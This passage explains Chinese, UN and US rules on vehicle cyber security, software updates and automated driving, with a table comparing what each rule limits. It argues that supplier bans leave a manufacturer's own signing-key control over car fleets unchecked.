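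China has mandatory standards for vehicle cyber security (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496). After an amendment, they apply to vehicle types submitted for approval from 1 July 2026. A third standard, GB 44721, covers Level 3 and Level 4 driving from July 2027. It requires manufacturers to submit safety documents and to manage risks from over-the-air updates and suppliers (Xiao and Ge, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, 2026). It also requires independent tests and minimum-risk manoeuvres (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). There must be a way to switch off automated driving (The Straits Times, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode.

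The US connected-vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, bans the sale of new passenger cars with certain communication or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030.

| Rule | Main control | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 and GB 44495 | Cyber security management and protection of the vehicle | An intruder's authority, but not the manufacturer's own |
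| UN Regulation 156 and GB 44496 | Managed and protected software updates | Authority to change the car's software |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185 | Safety management, evidence and monitoring | The driving system's authority, through the conditions in which it may operate |
| GB 44721 | Safety documents, independent tests and fallback manoeuvres | The driving system's authority, with management duties for updates |
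| US connected-vehicle rule | Ban on certain foreign software and hardware | Only the choice of supplier |

Uptane cannot protect cars from their own maker, which holds the signing keys and could misuse its access by choice or because its government forces it to. Restricting suppliers addresses this risk. But the US rule doesn't limit the control that permitted suppliers have over cars, so a car can comply even if one employee of an American company can stop the entire fleet.
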